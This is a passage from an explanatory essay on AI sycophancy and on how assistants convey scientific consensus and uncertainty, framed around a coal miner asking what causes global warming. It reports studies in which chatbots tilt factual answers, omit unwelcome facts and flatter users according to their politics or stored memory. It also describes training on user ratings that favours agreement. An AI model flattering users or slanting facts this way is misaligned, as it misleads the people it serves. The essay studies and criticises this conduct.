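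The ranking of models is more reliable than the exact scores. Two AI models wrote the prompts, and in conversation every tested model scored 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's prompts than on the other's. A low score doesn't prove good judgement, because a model that never changed its answer for any reason would also score low. The test covers only the first reply, so it doesn't measure what happens after the miner objects.

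### Facts after a long political chat

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, tested longer conversations. They had a DeepSeek model play users of five political identities, from far left to far right. Each simulated user argued about immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, or with Grok. The researchers then asked the chatbot factual questions in the same session, worded identically for every user.

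When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave a plain "no" to centrists and liberals more than 85% of the time, but to the most conservative users only about 60% to 70% of the time. Its other replies made much the same claim less firmly, typically acknowledging "concerns" or "allegations" before adding that investigations had found no evidence.

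ChatGPT almost always denied that vaccines do more harm than good, whoever was asking. Its account of the main cause of global warming did not vary with the user's politics, and Grok's varied only slightly. This is encouraging for the miner, but the simulated users had not argued about climate, whereas he would be asking about the claim he hoped to hear confirmed.

The chatbots were less consistent when the researchers asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. For example, ChatGPT's confidence that the 2020 elections were secure differed even between the two conservative identities. If a model states different levels of confidence in the same claim to different users, it can't be well calibrated for all of them, unless some have given it new evidence.

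The chatbots agreed with users far more readily than they changed facts. *AI Pandering* reports that they moved towards the user's original view in 60% to 90% of conversations. But the researchers relied partly on the simulated users to judge whether they had won the argument, so a polite reply could count as agreement. The researchers also warn that the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly than most people do, so real conversations may produce less pandering.

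### When the assistant remembers the user

An assistant with a memory can take the miner's job into account even if he mentioned it only in an earlier conversation. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 American students, averaging 90 queries per person. They gave five models these conversations, or a short profile drawn from them, and asked for advice about ten personal disputes. The disputes came from an online forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong.

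Jain and colleagues counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Without any history, 30% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36% from Claude Sonnet 4 were sycophantic. Adding a memory profile raised the rate by about 45 percentage points for Gemini and 33 for Claude, while adding the full conversations raised it by only 12 points for Gemini and 2 for Claude. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the profile or the conversations. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, so the instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user.

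The students also rated explanations of possible government policies on ten topics, including climate change. The explanations came closer to a student's politics only when the model could infer those politics. Even then, the increase was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Jain and colleagues did not test factual questions, so their results show that memory can increase flattery, but not that it changes a model's factual answers.

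### What an answer leaves out

The *factual core* of an answer is its claims, figures and stated confidence, not its order, examples or tone. An assistant can reasonably change the order and examples to suit the user. It could discuss the sun's output with the miner and something else with a campaigner, as long as it told both that people are causing the warming. An assistant becomes sycophantic when it leaves out a relevant fact because the user wouldn't like it.

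In the experiment on identity and opinion, AI judges recorded how often a comment left out one side's facts or arguments, and how often it ignored trade-offs and treated one position as the only defensible one.

| What the model knew about the user | Left out one side's facts or arguments | Treated one side as the only defensible one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 18% |
| Political group | 20% | 30% |
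| Opinion | 28% | 38% |
| Both | 39% | 49% |

A group label caused fewer obvious distortions than an opinion did, but the models' positions still clearly shifted. Sycophancy towards a group is therefore particularly hard to spot, because the user hasn't asked for agreement and the answer looks balanced.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found similar selectivity in ordinary advice. They gave people 30 kinds of decision, such as how much money to share with a stranger, and listed 201 points that a chatbot might raise. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a point if it supported what the user was already inclined to do. On average, 62% of the points it made supported that inclination.

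Someone who checked each sentence for errors could miss these omissions. A developer can find them with a paired-prompt test, by listing the relevant facts in advance and counting how many appear in the answers to each side. For the miner's question, the list might include the cause of the warming, the evidence on the sun, and how certain scientists are. If the campaigner's answer contains all three and the miner's leaves out the evidence on the sun, the assistant has withheld the fact he most needed.

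An assistant can also change its recommendations to suit the user's politics. In Bisbee and colleagues' study, 98% of Grok's recommendations of the left-wing writer Naomi Klein went to the most left-wing simulated user. ChatGPT even suggested health-food restaurants to that user about three times as often as to any other. A conservative who doubts an answer and asks where to check it may therefore get sources that support those doubts.

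Selective information probably does more harm than flattering language. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), participants learned about ranked-choice voting from AI search results that favoured or opposed it, written in a neutral or sycophantic tone. The slant strongly affected their attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller effect. However, few people have a firm view of ranked-choice voting, and participants who already knew about it were less affected by both slant and tone.

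### Why users learn less even when they expect flattery

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why users who know that assistants flatter people can only partly allow for it. The AI adviser in the model has more information than the user. It has two objectives, to be accurate and to make the user feel well off, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

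Suppose an assistant knows whether a city's rent-control law has reduced construction, and a tenant who supports the law thinks there is a 50% chance that it has but hopes that it hasn't. A completely honest assistant would tell her the truth, and she would end up certain and correct.

Now suppose the assistant also tries to please her. It gives her the good news whenever it is true, but also in 40% of the cases where the law has reduced building. She will hear good news in 70% of all cases, including 20% where it is false.

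- If she knows about this habit, she can work out that the good news is true in 0.50 / 0.70, or about 71%, of cases. She isn't misled on average, but she has learned less than she would have from an honest answer.
- If she takes the assistant at its word, she becomes certain that the law is harmless, and she is wrong in 20% of all cases.

The assistant would slant its answers the other way for a landlord who opposes the law. If both users trusted it completely, the tenant would conclude 70% of the time that the law was harmless, and the landlord 30% of the time. Their beliefs about the law would diverge even though the assistant had the correct answer.

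In Egorov and Sonin's model, better-informed people get more informative and less politically biased advice. But when people become better at seeing through the bias, the advice can get worse. The distortion matters most when a person's hopes and beliefs diverge. A miner who hopes global warming is natural but fears it isn't would be at more risk than one who is already sure it is, perhaps because an adviser gains little by reassuring someone who doesn't need it.

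This suggests a better test, in which researchers vary what a user hopes separately from what the user believes. Egorov and Sonin show how researchers could then infer from the answers how closely the AI follows the truth, even when they can't change the truth itself. Tests such as the Pander Score vary what the user seems to believe, which often also hints at what the user hopes.

Conlon and Schwardmann offer a more optimistic model, in which experienced users correct for the slant and lose nothing. The two models differ in their assumptions about how flattery changes a message. If an assistant adds the same praise to every answer, users can correct for it, as they would for bathroom scales that always read two kilograms heavy. If it sometimes withholds bad news, knowing that it does so doesn't tell users what a particular answer left out.

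### What sycophancy does to people

In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and ran three experiments with 2,405 people. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, including when the user had deceived someone. After discussing a personal conflict with a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust*, participants also trusted the sycophantic replies more and said they were more likely to return to that model for advice. They rated sycophantic and balanced replies as equally neutral.

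In a 2025 study of political conversations by Steve Rathje and colleagues, chatbots told to agree with people made their attitudes more extreme and certain, while chatbots told to disagree had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and saw them as less biased. The change in attitudes came from one-sided facts, while people's enjoyment came from validation. This fits the ranked-choice voting experiment, and it means that removing compliments from an answer won't make it safe. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the standard chatbots in the Rathje study had no effect on political attitudes.

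Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths (2026) showed how selected evidence can mislead even a careful reasoner. They had 557 people play a version of a puzzle from 1960, in which players learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and try to discover it. Suppose a player guesses "even numbers that rise by two", but the real rule is much broader, and only a tenth of the sequences it allows fit her guess. If she thinks an AI picks examples at random from those that fit the real rule, then 8, 10, 12 looks ten times as likely under her guess as under the broader rule, so she becomes much more confident. But if the AI chose that example because it fitted her guess, she has learned nothing about which rule is right.

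In the experiment, an ordinary language model reduced people's chances of discovering the rule and inflated their confidence about as much as a model told to be sycophantic. People who saw randomly chosen examples discovered the rule five times as often. The miner would face the same problem if an assistant kept showing him true examples of past natural warming.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results are the main evidence on the other side. Each of their 1,510 participants said which way they were leaning before making each of ten decisions. Compared with people who had no chat, those who talked to the ordinary chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer to people with the opposite leaning. Their answers also became slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. A more sycophantic version brought people together less but did not push them apart. Of 249 researchers who predicted the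 result, 82% expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

These findings conflict less than they seem to because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and Rathje's teams made some chatbots more agreeable and others more critical, which shows the effect of extra flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no advice. A sycophantic assistant can still mention something a person hadn't considered, so people may learn from it, but less than they would from an honest one. Most of the 30 decisions also had little to do with anyone's identity, so although they show that flattery doesn't always lead to extreme choices, they can't show how the miner would respond to a slanted answer about coal.

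### Why user ratings can't fix the problem

In an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, which can favor agreement. The company later said that this had probably weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Training a model to sound warmer can also make it less accurate.

But users don't want unlimited flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers also sent standard messages to 102 other models and found no sign that newer ones were more sycophantic. People may prefer agreement to criticism but dislike more flattery than they are used to. If so, ratings would tend to keep sycophancy near its present level.

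Ratings are even less useful for catching omissions. A rater who sees only the miner's answer can't know that the campaigner received an extra fact. Developers could show raters both answers, or pay experts to check each answer against a list of relevant facts.

They could also hide the user's view from the model while it works out the facts. Brian Christian and Matan Mazor (2026) found that models became less sycophantic when they could consult a copy of themselves that had not been given the biasing information. In the miner's case, the copy would be asked only what is causing the present warming. The assistant could then use what he had said about himself to decide which evidence to explain first.

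## How should an answer show how settled a claim is?

After working out the facts, an assistant still has to tell the user how settled they are. The flattering reply to the miner truthfully mentioned details still under debate, but it left him thinking that the cause itself was in doubt. An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and present one side of a live debate among experts as established.

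### What each kind of dispute needs

On a settled question, the answer should state the finding plainly, then give the evidence. The assistant could tell the miner that people have caused essentially all of the warming since the late nineteenth century. It could add that the lower atmosphere has warmed while the upper atmosphere has cooled, a pattern that extra carbon dioxide produces and a brighter sun would not. He can look that up rather than take anyone's word for it.

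When experts disagree, the answer should show how they divide and why. Suppose a café owner who fears for her business asks whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, used a poll on this question of economists at leading American universities. Of those with an opinion, 38% agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would noticeably reduce low-skilled workers' chances of getting a job, 36% disagreed and 27% were uncertain. One economist argued that high unemployment among these workers showed their wages were already too high. Another replied that the evidence showed no effect on jobs. The assistant should give the café owner both arguments and the split. It would also help her to know that the effect probably depends on how large the increase is compared with local wages.

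In other disputes, the assistant needs to say what each figure counts. A man who thinks officials exaggerated the pandemic might ask how many people COVID-19 killed in 2020 and 2021. Governments reported about 5.4 million deaths, while the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million *excess deaths*, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal years. The reported total misses many people who died without being tested, and the excess total includes people who died of something else because the hospitals were full. If the assistant gives him only one number, he will reasonably wonder why it chose that one.

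If a question mixes facts and values, the assistant should answer the factual part and say where that part ends. In the same poll, 86% of economists agreed that letting taxis charge more at busy times makes consumers better off, and 4% disagreed. One dissenter called it "probably a good policy, but some people will lose", objecting to the idea that an efficient system is automatically good for people. An assistant can tell someone who struggles to afford the higher fares that most economists expect them to bring more taxis onto the road. It should leave her to judge whether it is fair that richer people get home first in the rain.

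### Two quoted experts can hide a lopsided vote

Journalists often try to be fair by quoting one expert from each side. Koehler tested how this affects readers who can also see the full count of expert opinion. Each of 393 Americans read one of four economic statements. Economists largely agreed on two of them, about taxi fares and a carbon tax. For example, 93% thought a carbon tax was a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars. They were split on the other two, about the minimum wage and whether automation had held down wages. Every participant saw the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed and were uncertain. Some also read two short comments, which they knew came from economists on opposite sides.

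Participants estimated how likely two randomly chosen economists from the panel were to share an opinion. For the carbon tax, with 5% uncertain and 2% opposed, the right answer is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%. For the minimum wage, it is about 35%. The two comments did not change either figure, yet people who read them perceived much less agreement on the carbon tax and taxi fares, while their impression of the divided topics hardly changed. They were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on the high-consensus topics to guide government policy.

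Whether quoting people does harm depends on which quotes are chosen. In an earlier experiment with film reviews, Koehler found that readers who saw a very positive and a very negative review of each film rated the critics' agreement about 1.1 standard deviations lower than readers who saw only the counts. Readers who saw two typical reviews rated it higher. People seem to make too little allowance for how an example was chosen. In a 1980 experiment, viewers of an interview with a cruel prison guard thought worse of guards in general, even when they knew this guard was unusual.

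A plain statement of where the evidence lies may correct readers' sense of expert agreement better than a table of counts. In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and David Rapp found that reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, even when the consensus view appeared beside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. People who then read a weight-of-evidence statement showed no such drop, and some of their estimates and beliefs became more accurate than before. Koehler's readers saw the counts but had to work out for themselves how to weigh the two comments in light of them, which may be why the comments still misled them somewhat.

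Adding more voices to the majority side has worked less well. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed people a mock television debate about a vaccine. Some saw three advocates of vaccination facing three deniers, and others saw five facing one. The larger majority did not reduce the harm denial did to people's attitudes, but a warning about false balance before the debate did. However, these experiments, with 887 people in all, relied on university students and a made-up disease, so participants had no existing loyalties to defend.

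Unlike a television producer, an assistant has no guests to invite, so it can easily leave the lone dissenter out of a short answer about the cause of global warming. If the miner asks about a sceptical scientist he heard on the radio, the assistant should explain the scientist's argument fairly, then say how few climate scientists accept it and what evidence counts against it.

### Telling people that scientists agree

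A consensus message is the shortest way to say that a question is settled. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but their belief in the scientific finding by only 0.12. If you picked at random one person who had read the message and one who hadn't, the one who had read it would give the higher estimate of agreement about 65% of the time, but would have the stronger belief only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

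The 27-country test found the same gap, and its effect on support for public action on climate change was close to zero (0.02 standard deviations). It also gives one reason the effects are small. Before reading anything, participants put the agreement among climate scientists at about 85% on average. The true figure is at least 97%, so most had little to learn. People on the political right and people who distrusted climate scientists started with lower estimates and corrected them by more, which is the opposite of what identity-protective cognition would predict. But the participants were mostly urban graduates, who may have been easier to persuade than the miner's workmates.

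Critics say that these messages mainly teach people to repeat a number. Someone who has just read that 97% of climate scientists agree can raise their estimate a minute later without believing it matters. In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, Dan Kahan reanalysed a study that had presented perceived agreement as a gateway to other beliefs about the climate, and pointed to experiments with worse results, including one in which the message backfired among politically sophisticated Republicans. The pooled results make it unlikely that the messages generally backfire, but they support the critics' main point that the change in belief is small.

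Vaccines may be an exception. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* reports that people who read about medical agreement believed less strongly that vaccines cause autism, with an average rating of 2.15 compared with 3.07 in the control group. But the control group had only 43 people, so the true difference could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.6. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues found too few vaccine experiments to draw a conclusion.

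A sentence about agreement is short and true, so an assistant should still include it alongside the evidence.

### Ranges and vague caveats

Many correct answers are uncertain, and experts sometimes worry that the public will trust them less if they admit this. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this worry in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In one experiment, British participants read that 101,000 more people had come to the United Kingdom from the European Union in 2017 than had left. Some also saw a range, "between 68,000 and 132,000". Others read that the exact figure was uncertain and could be higher or lower.

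The vague sentence lowered trust more than the range did. Across four experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and left trust in the people who produced it almost unchanged. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and in its producers by 0.21. People's attitudes to immigration did not change how they responded to either. Writing "around" or "an estimated" before the number did not lower trust, but readers didn't notice that it expressed doubt, so it isn't much use as a warning.

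The same team then ran a test with about 1,500 readers of the BBC News website. Readers who saw that unemployment was "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" recognised that the figure was less certain but did not trust it less.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding the range, 10% to 34%, lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague caveat instead lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat reliably reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points. These losses are small, and an older reader would want to know that the range runs from about half the estimate to twice it.

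When van der Bles and colleagues made the range around a number narrower or wider, readers' sense of how uncertain the number was hardly changed, probably because they had nothing to compare the range with. An assistant should therefore say what the range means for the user's question. If a user asks whether EU immigration added to the population in 2017, the assistant can point out that even the bottom of the range is well above zero.

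Saying that experts disagree has a different effect from giving a range. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020) covered 48 experiments and found that most of the harmful effects came from studies that presented uncertainty as conflict among scientists. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (0.09 standard deviations), while reporting a lack of consensus slightly lowered it (0.12). An assistant shouldn't hide a real disagreement to avoid that loss, but it often has a choice of words. Climate scientists give a range for how much the planet will warm, and an assistant that turned the range into "scientists disagree about future warming" would lose trust by being less accurate.

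### Doubt that pleases the reader

Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies and found that stating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. An earlier paper suggests that this average can hide opposite reactions that cancel out, which matters for invested users. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, asked 1,001 Americans whether extreme weather had become more common since 1900. Participants then read that hurricanes in the United States had or had not become more frequent, with or without an explicit statement of uncertainty.

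People trusted the report much more when it matched what they already believed, but this difference almost disappeared when the report included a statement admitting doubt. The statement raised trust among people whose beliefs the report contradicted and lowered it among people whose beliefs it supported. The pattern was similar but weaker in an experiment on vaccine safety.

An assistant can therefore earn some of the miner's trust honestly, by telling him about real uncertainties about the climate. But a developer who measured only trust would be tempted to add doubt to any unwelcome fact, because doing so would make sceptical users happier. Dries and colleagues found that mentioning uncertainty also made people less likely to believe a report that hurricanes had become more frequent, whatever they had thought before. An assistant that added unjustified doubt for sceptics would be flattering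 them, leaving them with less accurate beliefs and more trust in the assistant.

### The IPCC's scale

Climate scientists have a system that ties words to numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses these terms in its reports:

| Term | Probability that the statement is true |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
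| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Each chapter first rates confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is, how good it is and how well it agrees. If the evidence allows it, the chapter then attaches a probability term to the finding. For example, the 2021 report says that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, and that the true figure is likely to be between 2.5°C and 4°C. "Likely" means there may be as much as a one-in-three chance that the figure falls outside that range. On the miner's question, the report calls human influence on the warming "unequivocal" instead of using the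 scale.

The scale works less well for readers who don't know it. David Budescu and colleagues have shown since 2009 that ordinary readers take its terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended, so they read "very likely" as much lower than 90%. Dries and colleagues note that how people read the terms also depends on their politics and their views on climate change. Budescu's group found that readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numbers beside the words. An assistant can easily do that by writing "likely (at least a two-in-three chance)".

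Stating the strength of the evidence separately from the probability would also help with other topics. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and a person who knows nothing about an obscure medical claim might also give it a 50% chance of being true. A user should know which kind of 50% an assistant means, because new research could easily change the medical estimate but won't change the coin's odds.

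### Can language models match their words to their confidence?

A model can use such a scale well only if its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers test this on questions with known answers, checking, for example, whether about 80% of the answers a model gave with 80% confidence were correct. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that large models came close to this on multiple-choice questions. But later training can make the match worse. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on one set of exam questions rose from under 1 percentage point after pre-training to about 7 points after the training that made it a chat assistant.

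Those confidence figures come from probabilities inside the model. Users see only the wording, which can sound much more confident. Miao Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that models asked to state their confidence mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%. Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva asked models the same questions repeatedly and found that the models often answered without any hedge even when their answers contradicted one another.

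Scoring rules help explain why. Adam Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right then gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance, so developers who train for high scores train models to guess. Penalizing errors would change this. If each wrong answer lost three points, a model with probability *p* of being right would expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is above zero only when *p* is over 75%.

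Users can also misjudge a well-calibrated model. In experiments that Mark Steyvers and colleagues published in 2025, people read models' answers and estimated how likely each was to be correct. They trusted the models' standard explanations too much, but their estimates improved when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. This is another reason to keep answers short, which seemed to do little harm in the conspiracy experiments.

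Plain expressions of doubt can protect users from a model's mistakes. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI search tool that was sometimes wrong. When the tool began uncertain answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. These results are compatible with the research on vague caveats, because van der Bles and Kerr's teams measured trust in sound numbers, which is worth preserving. Kim's team measured whether people avoided errors, which they can do by trusting bad answers less.

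An assistant's doubt about its own memory is different from doubt among experts. It could be 95% sure that economists are split over the minimum wage, but only 60% sure that it remembers the exact percentages. "I'm not sure" doesn't distinguish between the two. The assistant would serve the café owner better by saying firmly that economists disagree and noting that it should look up the figures, or better still, by looking them up and including them.

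Tests on questions with an answer key reveal little about whether a model can report what experts in a field think. In 2023, Romain Lacombe and colleagues tested this more directly by giving language models statements from recent IPCC reports and asking which of four confidence levels the scientists had assigned. The best result was 47% correct, compared with about 25% for guessing, and the models tended to overstate confidence in claims that the scientists had marked as low or medium. Those models are now several generations old, and current assistants can search the reports. But overstating weak findings would do more than any other error to discredit an assistant with the miner, because he could use a real exaggeration about the climate to dismiss the rest of what it says.

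### When the experts were wrong

The miner might rightly object that experts have been confidently wrong before. In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of children at high risk of allergies not to give them peanuts until age three, in order to prevent peanut allergies. The academy withdrew the advice in 2008 for lack of evidence. In 2015, a trial with 640 high-risk infants found that 17% of those who avoided peanuts were allergic to them at age five, compared with 3% of those who ate them regularly. The advice had therefore probably caused some peanut allergies.

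Economists' views on the minimum wage changed too. In a survey from the 1970s, 90% of American economists agreed, at least with qualifications, that a minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers. In Koehler's poll, the figure was 38%. The question in that poll was about a noticeable effect, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the wording probably doesn't explain so large a fall. An assistant that called the matter settled in 1980 would have misled the café owner, even though it described the profession's view correctly.

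Official messages can change faster than the science. In March 2020, the World Health Organization flatly told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, but it later accepted that it was. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* notes that authorities did not always explain candidly why their pandemic advice had changed, and that some people came to see the advice as untruthful. It also warns against relying on expert opinion without knowing its basis, since experts may not have read all the relevant research and may have conflicts of interest.

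Admitting uncertainty at the start seems to limit the loss of trust when advice changes. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which people learned that a COVID-19 vaccine worked less well than a government representative had first said. Trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less among people whose first message had mentioned uncertainty. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a study of 800 people in which an invented health authority had to reverse its statement on a vaccine's side effects. Most research on uncertainty misses this benefit because it measures trust only once, straight after the message.

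Experts can also share a political outlook. A 2016 study of voter registration at 40 leading American universities found about 4.5 registered Democrats for every Republican among economists, and about 17 among psychologists. This could affect which questions they ask and which results they check twice, though it doesn't make their findings false. A conservative user has some reason to discount a consensus among psychologists about the psychology of conservatives. The economists' poll is more reassuring because its organisers deliberately chose people with different political affiliations, and an assistant can tell a suspicious user about this.

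Still, some consensuses rest on stronger evidence than others. The peanut advice was based on caution and very little direct evidence, and a single good trial overturned it. The case for human-caused warming is based on nineteenth-century physics and on separate measurements from satellites, oceans and ice. The IPCC also reached its conclusion gradually. In 1995, it said only that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence. It called human activity the likely main cause of recent warming in 2001, the very likely cause in 2007 and the extremely likely cause in 2013, before dropping the qualification in 2021. A miner who distrusts experts may find that history more persuasive than the figure of 97%, because it shows that scientists said so when they were unsure.

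## Do affirmation, shared values and a warmer tone help?

The miner may understand the climate evidence and still find it painful, since it suggests that the work he and his father did caused harm. Psychologists have tried several ways to make such facts less threatening. Methods that only make people feel better about themselves have mostly failed in large tests. Explaining the facts more clearly has worked somewhat better.

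### Self-affirmation

The psychologist Claude Steele proposed in 1988 that people want to see themselves as good and capable overall, and that they resist facts that threaten this view. If he was right, they should resist less after thinking about something else they are proud of. In a *self-affirmation* exercise, a person picks a value that matters to them and writes about a time when it made them feel good about themselves. On this theory, the miner would find it easier to hear the facts about coal if he had just written about raising his daughter.

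Nyhan and Reifler (2017), in *The roles of information deficits and identity threat*, compared this exercise with showing people a clear graph. In October 2008, they asked about 1,000 Americans whether insurgent attacks in Iraq had fallen after President Bush sent more troops. Attacks had fallen sharply, which was awkward for people who wanted the troops to leave. The table shows the estimated share of this group that wrongly said attacks had increased or stayed the same.

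| | Saw no graph | Saw a graph of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No affirmation | 56% | 33% |
| Affirmation | 40% | 38% |

Affirmation seemed to help people who saw no graph, perhaps because some of them already suspected the truth and became more willing to admit it. But the graph helped more, and affirmation added nothing to it. An assistant would always give the facts too, so the right-hand column is the relevant one.

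The other two experiments also provided little evidence that affirmation helps. In one, on job growth under President Obama, it helped only a subgroup that the researchers chose after their planned analysis had found no effect. In the other, they asked Republicans whether global temperatures had risen over the previous thirty years, and affirmation had inconsistent effects. A graph of the temperature data reduced the share of strong Republicans who answered wrongly from 35% to 12%, and the share of other Republicans from 49% to 10%. A paragraph describing the same data made no reliable difference.

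Eight research teams later pooled 11 experiments on self-affirmation in politics, including these three. The exercise had no overall effect, and it did no more for people whose identity was under threat than for anyone else. The estimated difference was zero on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of error of about 0.01. The experiments measured different things, so the average is rough, and affirmation may still work in some unidentified setting. *New research challenges a major theory about political bias* (Petrova, 2026) describes a similar failure, in which helping people manage their emotions did not narrow the partisan gap in accepting fact-checks. An assistant therefore has good reason to draw the miner a graph rather than begin by praising his hard work.

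### Appealing to the audience's own values

*Moral reframing* means arguing for a position in terms of values the audience already holds. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that people tend to argue from their own moral values even when addressing the other side. In experiments they published in 2015, conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans than after reading an argument about fairness.

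*Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko and colleagues, 2016) reported that appeals to patriotism and similar values made conservatives more favourable to environmental protection. But *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) repeated the work in two studies, and the appeals did not bring conservatives closer to liberals in either.

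In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of them shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. The messages worked about equally well on both parties, which is evidence against the idea that a message must suit its audience's politics. None of the ten increased donations to environmental causes.

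A systematic review, *Framing Morality*, found more favourable results. Moral appeals often worked better when they matched the audience's ideology, though some non-moral appeals worked just as well and some moral ones backfired. But journals publish successes more readily than failures, and a review of published work can therefore overstate how well these appeals work, so the large tests whose plans were fixed in advance deserve more weight.

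The results may be mixed partly because researchers guessed people's values from their politics. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 3,455 people, who were asked what they valued most. Most liberals and most conservatives said care and compassion. Climate messages built around a person's top value modestly increased concern and support for climate policy. Messages based on a wrong guess about that value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

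Most of this research measured people's concern or their support for policies. The miner asked what is causing the warming, and appealing to his values gives him no evidence about the cause.

### Asking people to think differently

Flynn, Nyhan and Reifler argue that political misperceptions typically come from motivated reasoning, which a reminder to be accurate might counteract. Such reminders are called *accuracy prompts*, and the best-known one asks people to judge whether one unrelated headline is true before they decide which news to share. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2020 that it made people more selective about sharing COVID-19 news. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues repeated the experiment and found no significant effect in their first 701 participants and only a small one after raising the total to 1,583. Pennycook and David Rand then pooled 20 of their own group's experiments,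 with 26,863 people, and found that accuracy prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by about 10% in relative terms.

But people can stop sharing a claim and still believe it. Steve Rathje and colleagues came closer to measuring belief in 2023, when they paid Americans small sums for judging headlines correctly. The payments reduced the partisan gap in those judgements by about 30%. An assistant can't pay its users, and some of the reduction may reflect a change in what people were willing to say rather than what they believed.

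A more specific instruction may do better than a general reminder. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students conflicting studies on the death penalty. Telling the students to be fair and unbiased did not stop them from favoring studies that supported their own views. The bias disappeared when the researchers asked students whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite. These were small experiments with students, but an assistant could easily suggest the same question to someone reading an unwelcome study.

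Teachers sometimes go further and make students argue for a side they reject. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 527 Americans. Of these, 469 talked with a chatbot and 58 wrote an essay alone. In the chatbot group, some people argued for their own view on a topic such as postal voting while the chatbot opposed them, and others had to argue against their own view while the chatbot defended it.

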